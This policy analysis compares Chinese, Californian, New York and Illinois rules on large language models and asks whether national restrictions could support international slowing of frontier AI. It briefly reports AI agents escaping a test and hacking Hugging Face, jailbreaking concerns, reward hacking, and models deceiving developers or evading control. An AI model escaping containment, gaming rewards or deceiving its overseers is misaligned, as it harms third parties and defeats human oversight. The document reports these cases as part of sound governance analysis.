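# Can national regulation of large language models support international restraint on advanced AI?

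## The question and the terms it needs

Governments restrict large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly for domestic reasons. Some want to control political speech, and others worry about crime, public safety or military rivals. Separately, some researchers, officials and AI company employees want the option of slowing the most advanced AI everywhere. That would normally take an agreement between countries, above all the United States and China, where developers build nearly all the leading models. The question is whether a government that slows its own developers for domestic reasons helps the world to slow down together.

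A case from June 2026 illustrates the question. According to the German broadcaster DW, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said that it would give federal agencies its future frontier models to test before release, and that it hoped the arrangement might offer "the beginning of a template for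 effective global coordination".

The order governed who could use two finished models. It did not limit the training of the next ones, and its stated purpose was national security. Still, it took a leading model out of service worldwide at short notice, and the company subject to it saw the settlement as a possible start for international rules. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what exactly a national rule restricts, and explaining that requires describing how these systems are made.

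### How developers build a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of a word should come next. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and filter text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets an example wrong. Post-training refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, content filters and perhaps web access. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

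Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less equipment than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. A state is therefore much more likely to notice a large training run than to find every copy of the resulting model.

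A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "frontier AI" similarly, for general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. The frontier advances, so a rule that sets a fixed level of performance will cover more developers over time.

Laws often identify frontier models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Developers can estimate this figure before a run begins, which is convenient for regulators, but it is an imperfect measure of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the bottom of that range, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years. The *International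 AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. A threshold that counts only pre-training compute would miss the compute used for both.

### Where a state can act

Governments can intervene earliest at the hardware stage. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a government can track chip sales and require operators to report what they own. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technical readiness of compute thresholds and data-centre monitoring as high, and that of mechanisms inside the chips as low.

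At the training stage, a state can ban or license runs above a compute threshold, or regulate the data used in them. Use inside the company is easier to overlook. A developer may use a model for its own research before the public sees it, and outsiders usually know little about this. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. A rule on public chatbots would not cover this internal use.

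A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Users can remove safeguards from such a model more easily than from one that runs on a company's own servers. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so any effective rule has to apply before publication.

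Most people use these models through publicly available services. States can require an assessment before a service launches (a procedure known in China as *filing*), restrict what the model may answer, or stage the release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports a staged release in 2026, when US officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Finally, export rules decide what foreigners may buy or use. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, with Dutch and Japanese cooperation. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, suggests that the motives were largely military and economic.

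| Point of control | Typical rules | What they mainly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Tracking of chip sales; reports on large clusters | How much computing power developers have |
| Training | Ban or licence above a compute threshold; rules on training data | Capability of new models; with data rules, also content |
| Use inside the company | Age or capability limits on models that do AI research; auditors on site | Speed of further development |
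| Release of weights | Testing, or a prohibition, before publication | Spread of capability to others |
| Public service | Filing, restrictions on answers, staged release | Content and misuse |
| Export | Licences for chips; limits on foreign users | Other countries' capability or access |

### Content control and capability restraint

*Content control* means rules on what a model may say to the public, made to protect political or social order. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which require output to respect socialist values, are the leading example. *Capability restraint* means measures that limit how capable new models become, or how fast. A state can have either without the other. Under content control alone, a company can train an extremely strong model and then filter its answers about politics. A government could also cap training compute without regulating what the resulting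 models say.

In practice, content control may also restrain capability. Compliance takes staff and time, and a firm that faces penalties for a bad answer may launch later or invest less. Abiri and Huang (2023) argue in *A Red Flag?* that Chinese regulators wanted to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. If so, the restraint was intended and not only a side effect. But they inferred this intention from the text of the rules and from Chinese policy in related fields. They were writing in the year the rules took effect, when nobody could yet measure how the rules had affected the models.

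*Slowing*, the broadest term for restraint, means that progress is less rapid than it would otherwise have been, whether or not anyone planned it. *Pacing* is a policy, which AI Futures Project defines as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. The term spread in July 2026 with a statement in which employees of the leading companies asked for tools to set the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

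In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find "pacing" too vague and propose a conditional version. The government would specify which uses of AI in AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making the research safer. Progress under this scheme could still be much faster than it is today. Endorsing pacing therefore doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to slow down from today's pace, and two governments could endorse it while meaning quite different things.

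A *pause* is a temporary stop to making frontier models more capable. AI Futures Project describes one blunt way to impose it, which is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A *ban* has no fixed end, though it can have conditions for lifting it. An open letter reproduced in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

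People have talked past one another on these points before. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, identifies four different proposals called a "pause": a halt of fixed length, such as six months; a halt that begins just before AI becomes dangerous; a halt until a regulator is ready; and a total stop.

### Leads and distillation

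How long a country can slow down without falling behind depends on its *lead*, the time by which its best models are ahead of another country's. The reasoning in the 2023 debate was that if a rival is two years behind, the leader can stop for slightly less than two years and still be first. This is hard to apply because nobody knows the lead precisely.

The figure also depends on what the leader does. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. This can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation alone cannot take a follower past the leader, because it needs a stronger model to copy. AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would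 need roughly a year to catch up if US developers halted, since much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. These are one group's estimates, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that restraint in the leading country can also slow its followers, at least until they come close.

### Substitute, support or obstacle

A *unilateral measure* is a restriction that one country adopts without waiting for others. A *conditional measure* starts, tightens or lapses depending on what other countries do. Either kind can relate to an international agreement in one of three ways.

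National regulation could be a **substitute** for a treaty if every country with frontier developers restrained them for its own reasons. CeSIA argues that domestic rules cannot suffice because no country has a monopoly on AI development, the harms cross borders, and governments hesitate to be strict for fear of falling behind. A substitute is somewhat more plausible than this suggests because the developers are concentrated in two countries, so only two governments would have to act. But both would have to restrain the same thing during the same years, and neither would have *verification*, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

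National measures could also be an **obstacle**. In the 2023 debate, the researcher Nora Belrose predicted that a pause in some countries would send the least cautious researchers to others, whose governments would use the opportunity to get ahead. Restrictions aimed at a rival may also persuade it to build its own supply and to distrust later offers.

Or they could be a **support**, too weak to replace an agreement but strong enough to make one more likely or more effective. This might happen in four ways.

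A slowdown in one country may give others *extra time* to write rules or make systems safer, because they feel less pressure to hurry. Abiri and Huang argue that China's regulations gave the rest of the world such a "much-needed respite". This is true only if the rules slowed Chinese developers and other countries treated the delay as time to think rather than a chance to get ahead.

A government may copy a rule that another has tried. CeSIA describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union standards worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and foreign legislators copy the text. AI Futures Project thinks China might follow American pacing of AI development because it also wants that development to be safe. But copying a halt means giving up a possible advantage, a larger sacrifice than adopting a product standard. Earlier national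 moratoria on risky technologies, and other countries' responses to them, are therefore a better comparison.

National regulation could supply people who can inspect data centres, test models and count compute, all of whom an international agreement would need. Barnett argues that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, so a country that builds this infrastructure for domestic use has already built part of what a halt would require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, harmonise and monitor national regimes based on compute. But the Chinese government may not trust an inspector whom the US government trusts, and a filing system that records chatbots' answers may contain nothing about training runs. The open question is which national rules could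 become parts of an agreement, and with what changes.

*Bargaining position.* A country that already restrains its developers can offer to continue or threaten to stop. AI Futures Project proposes that the United States set a risk limit, tighten it if China regulates similarly and relax it if China speeds up. Countries can also bargain with access to hardware. Under the 2025 proposal for an international agency, only states with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. Such offers work only if the other side believes them and reciprocates, so evidence on how rivals respond when one country slows down matters most here.

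The machinery and bargaining routes also depend on a government that wants restraint. Thresholds, auditors and powers to suspend a model can equally be used for censorship, industrial policy or a race for military advantage. Fist and colleagues therefore require that their recommendations not create a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. The design of the rules cannot settle whether the governments that now hold such powers would use them to slow frontier AI, because that depends on the governments' incentives.

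## How China controls language models at home

China's main rule for language models governs the services companies offer to the public and largely does not cover model development. Since 2024, Chinese authorities have also written about dangerous capabilities, mostly in non-binding documents. In October 2026, they began requiring registration when companies transfer certain AI technologies abroad.

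### The Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC already had rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media such as deepfakes, and the Measures reuse procedures from both.

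Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own AI research without coming under the Measures. A bank that runs a model only for its staff is also exempt, as is a developer whose customers are all abroad.

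Under the political requirements in Article 4, providers and users must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, equality and patriotism. They must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also must not generate violent or obscene content or harmful falsehoods. The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and make their output more accurate.

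The Measures largely let companies decide how to achieve this. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as a producer of online content, much as if its staff had written the chatbot's answers. Officials can therefore judge a service by its output, regardless of the precautions the company took. When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and spreading the material, delete it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report the matter. Penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws contain no applicable penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

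Courts apply a milder test in suits for damages. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that an opinion of the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone does not make the provider liable. The official commentary adds that developers and providers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care. A company may therefore have to answer to the CAC for an output that would not make it liable in a civil court.

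Two further articles give officials information about providers and their models. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. The quoted phrase comes from older internet rules, and in practice it covers almost any chatbot open to the general public. Article 19 requires providers to tell inspectors where their training data came from, how much they used, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works. Inspectors can ask about training only once a model is part of a public service.

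### What the final text gave up

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023. When the final text appeared in July, the state planning commission and the science ministry had joined the CAC as issuers, and several duties were weaker.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products for the public | Public services; explicit exemption for developers without one |
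| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Services able to shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Unacceptable output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction and a report, with no fixed deadline |
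| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No separate fine; other laws apply |

Developers could not have met the draft's accuracy standard, because no known training method guarantees that everything a language model writes is true. The final version instead requires developers to make an effort to improve accuracy, and it adds articles encouraging domestic chips, shared computing resources and new applications. Article 1, in the translation by Digital Policy Alert, mentions the "healthy development" of generative AI before national security. These changes are some evidence against Abiri and Huang's view that the regulators wanted to slow the technology down.

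Narrowing the assessment duty made less difference than the table suggests, because most consumer chatbots are still subject to it. Companies that develop models without serving the public benefited most.

### Taking a chatbot through assessment and filing

The pass marks for public chatbots come from a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, rather than from the Measures. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published the document in February 2024.

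The company starts with its training data. Before collecting from a source, it checks a sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It samples again after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 items chosen randomly from the whole body of data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software that looks for keywords or classifies text also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

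Next the company writes questions to test the model. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs three question banks:

- A general bank of at least 2,000 questions covers all 31 risks. The company puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Human reviewers, keyword software and a classifier each have to reach that mark.
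- A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of at least 300, it must refuse 95% or more.
- A third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, religion and national heroes. In a sample of at least 300, it may refuse no more than 5%.

In samples of 300 questions, then, the model may answer up to 15 that it should have refused and refuse up to 15 that it should have answered. The third bank prevents a developer from passing the second test by making the model decline anything that mentions politics. To pass both, the model has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way, which takes more work than blocking a list of words. The company also needs such a list, with at least 10,000 keywords.

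The company then applies to the provincial office of the CAC. It submits its assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. The provincial office reviews these documents and tests the model itself, which matters because the company wrote its own questions and could have made them easy. If satisfied, the office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for a second review. An approved service receives a filing number, which it must display. Because the company cannot properly launch the service without this number, the procedure works much like a licence, even though the word "filing" suggests that the company merely informs the state.

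Another company whose app sends users' questions to this chatbot's model over the internet goes through a lighter procedure. It registers the app with the provincial office and names the filed model it uses.

TC260's document has since become a national standard, in force from November 1, 2025. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to decide on filings, so a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has little choice but to follow it.

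The CAC's published count of filed services was 302 at the end of 2024, 346 at the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November 2025. Many are specialised products for a single industry or company, so the count is a poor guide to the number of frontier developers. It does show that hundreds of firms have learned to pass the tests and that officials can process several hundred applications a year.

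None of the tests measures how capable a model is, so they are a clear case of content control.

### From political content to frontier risk

TC260's 2024 document did advise developers to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. It included no test or pass mark for these more dangerous capabilities.

The committee addressed these concerns at greater length in its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 (2024) presented the first version as a set of AI safety principles with guidelines for developers and users. That version separated risks that come from the technology itself from those that come from its use, and matched them with countermeasures. Version 2.0, released a year later on September 15, 2025, kept this structure. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that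 the new version divided the risks more finely and added principles for grading them. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle. The preface to version 2.0 attributed the update to advances "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

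Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in the same month that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of human control over AI and to the use of AI in biology.

All three versions of the framework are guidance. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that version 2.0 is not binding, though it might indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, will come next. The filing tests are a precedent, since they also began as a TC260 document without legal force and companies now have to pass them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as the CAC's way to keep its influence over AI policy without rushing out new binding rules. If so,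 the framework gives some idea of what worries Chinese regulators, but no company has yet had to hold back a model because of it.

Legislators have moved cautiously as well. In October 2025 they amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is binding law, but *AI Safety in China #23* calls the revision primarily a policy signal because it creates no new obligations for AI developers. The newsletter describes the revision as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Scholars have drafted such a law, but their drafts have no legal force.

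The rules on AI companions, meaning chatbots that imitate a friend or lover, do bind companies. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, calls them the broadest and strictest of their kind in the world. Providers must keep under-18s away from virtual romantic relationships and remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a human. They must also guard against emotional dependence and self-harm. With these rules, Chinese regulators have gone beyond political speech to the psychological effects of a product, though the duties still concern only a service and its users.

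In November 2026 Chinese authorities announced safety rules for the whole life cycle of AI. These could matter more for frontier development than any measure described so far, because the life cycle includes design and training, which are exempt from the 2023 rules if the model never reaches the public. Their effect depends on whether the final text covers such models and whether it sets limits or only requires paperwork.

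| Instrument | Legal status in early December 2026 | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Only through data rules for public services |
| Standard with the filing tests (2024, national since 2025) | Recommended, but decisive for filing | Only through data checks for public services |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to 3.0 (2024 to 2026) | Guidance | No |
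| Cybersecurity Law amendment (2026) | Binding, without new duties for AI developers | No |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Binding | No |
| Registration under Announcement No. 48 (2026) | Binding since October 16 | No, transfers abroad only |
| Export list under Announcement No. 48 | Draft | No, transfers abroad only |
| Life-cycle safety rules | Announced | Depends on the final text |

### Announcement No. 48

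The clearest Chinese definition of a frontier model so far comes from trade law. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15.

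Rong sets out the conditions for large models. The core technology of a model needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at the leading level worldwide, which the draft equates with a place in the top ten.

The tests can cover quite different models. In a *mixture-of-experts* design, only a small part of the model works on any one fragment of text. Such a model might have 2 trillion parameters, with 50 billion active at a time, and be trained on 30 trillion fragments. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the active parameters times the number of fragments, which here is 9 × 10^24 operations. This model would reach the size limit with less than a tenth of the compute in the first test.

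Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the ranking test moves with the frontier. But a developer can hardly know before training how its model will rank, and the result depends on which ranking officials use. The commerce ministry addresses outdated thresholds by revising its list of banned and restricted technology exports. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

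Several current models already meet one of the draft's tests. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks among the world's top ten. The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of the Kimi and Qwen models. ERNIE 5.0's weights are not public, so Baidu could not use this exemption.

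According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to state television, the draft also bans the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restricts models trained on "important data", two legal categories of sensitive information. Both rules apply regardless of a model's size. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have their own thresholds. Rong reports one test, which covers agents that can split a job into at least 20 subtasks, with 80% planning accuracy and 90% success on the subtasks. An agent above the performance limits cannot be exported if it mainly serves defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

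The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI that helps find software flaws. It covers chip design too, and methods for linking clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

How much these controls affect companies depends on what counts as an export. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua that the ministry defines an export as a transfer of restricted technology from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface receives only its answers, so no export takes place. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad is an export, but the ministry would grant a licence automatically if the computers belong to the Chinese company's own cloud.

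Future open-source models above the threshold would also need a licence but would get it automatically, while models that are already open fall outside the list, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry says companies could export practically as soon as they report. The draft therefore does little to stop Chinese developers from publishing frontier weights, but it would give officials notice of each release and a procedure that they could later make slower or conditional. Officials could easily build on the automatic licence if Beijing introduces graded rules for open models to balance their security risks against their benefits, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests it may.

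One part of the announcement already applies. From October 16 until the revised list takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the deal is already under way. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass into foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. On the form, they give the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the purpose and the expected price. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing.

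The government gives safety as one reason for the list. Its spokesperson said the controls on malicious-code technology should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and mentioned the risk of AI technology spreading or escaping control. Commercial and strategic reasons are at least as visible. Rong traces the rules partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who speak of preventing an outflow of core technologies. That aim would also explain why solar panels are on the same list as language models.

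For restraint on frontier AI, the timing of the control matters more than these motives. The thresholds apply only when the technology itself leaves the country, so a Chinese company can train a model with 10^27 operations, use it for its own research and sell access to it worldwide without applying for an export licence. Still, officials who apply the thresholds will need figures on training compute, parameters and capability, which the filing tests do not require.

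### What the companies do themselves

Some Chinese developers have adopted safety measures that no rule requires. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed voluntary AI safety commitments through an industry association. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. There are no penalties for breaking the commitments.

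DeepSeek described its risk controls in a safety report published with its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. Its online service first checks a conversation against a list of risky keywords. If there is a match, the service sends the conversation to another language model, which is told what to look for and decides whether to withdraw the answer. The company found that R1 was considerably safer with this system than without it. But people who download the open weights run the model without these controls. DeepSeek recommended that they install something similar, but it cannot enforce this.

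More recent measures deal with what models can do. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that Kimi's developer had curbed the model's use for cyberattacks and that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also covered DeepSeek's work against *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent scores well in training without doing the task properly. Such work also changes how a model behaves after release, so it can survive publication of the weights better than an external filter can.

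Companies have also begun to release models in stages. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was doing so with GLM-5.3 by September 10, according to Concordia AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that anyone could download the model by October 22. This kind of delay gives defenders some time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, but it doesn't stop the developer from training the next model in the meantime.

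The government may be encouraging such delays. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, a bulletin from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, lists a "willingness to slow model releases" alongside tighter regulation and a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips. She attributes all three to a long view of the competition, in which China aims to supply developing countries with AI systems and to use AI profitably in its own industries. On that view, delaying one model by a few weeks would do little harm to those aims, whereas halting training would do far more.

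## How other governments restrict development and release

American and European rules address what a frontier model can do more directly than China's binding rules do, but most of them only require developers to submit reports. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, and US officials suspended or delayed leading models in 2026 without a statute written for that purpose. Neither the United States nor the EU limits how much computing power a company may use for training.

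### Three American state laws

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. He then convened a working group to draft a policy for these models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments, and that SB 53 would turn these into law so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage to careless ones.

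AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving computation from pre-training to post-training. The law covers a company as soon as it starts such a training run, but the heavier duties apply only if the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

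These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In it, a company explains how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, and reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. The company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's law therefore covers internal use, which China's Interim Measures exempt.

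The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities.

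SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release. It comes closest to restraint by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company has promised to withhold a model with certain capabilities and releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the promise itself and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also tiny compared with the cost of building a leading system, so it will seldom determine whether a company releases one.

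SB 53 is deliberately light-touch. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench useless rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, gives public bodies some means to check what the companies claim, and is meant to produce evidence for later laws.

Two episodes in 2026 suggest that the evidence has gaps. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require either bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a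 way that materially raises such a risk. An intrusion that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In the other episode, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI had released its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) covered the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the group is right, the attorney general can seek a penalty, but the models are already in use.

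New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* puts at 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a text almost identical to California's, and legislators negotiated some additions to it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendment in March 2026, leaving a law without the prohibition on release.

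The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company affected. New York's more useful addition is a permanent office in its financial regulator, paid for by the developers, which can write further reporting rules without a new law.

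Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. He wanted the states to build a national framework because Congress had not, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). In another article, Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Few large developers could therefore avoid all three.

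The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit. The developer hires an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the developer followed its framework and met its other duties, and describes any material departures. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor can find that a developer broke its own rules but cannot hold back a model, and a developer with weak rules could pass.

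| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing before development | No | Disclosure statement | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

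*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The sponsors of these laws doubt that they are enough. On September 3, 2026, five legislators from the three states published a joint appeal to the companies for an industry-wide safety pact. The appeal followed new reports on the Hugging Face intrusion and coincided with the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

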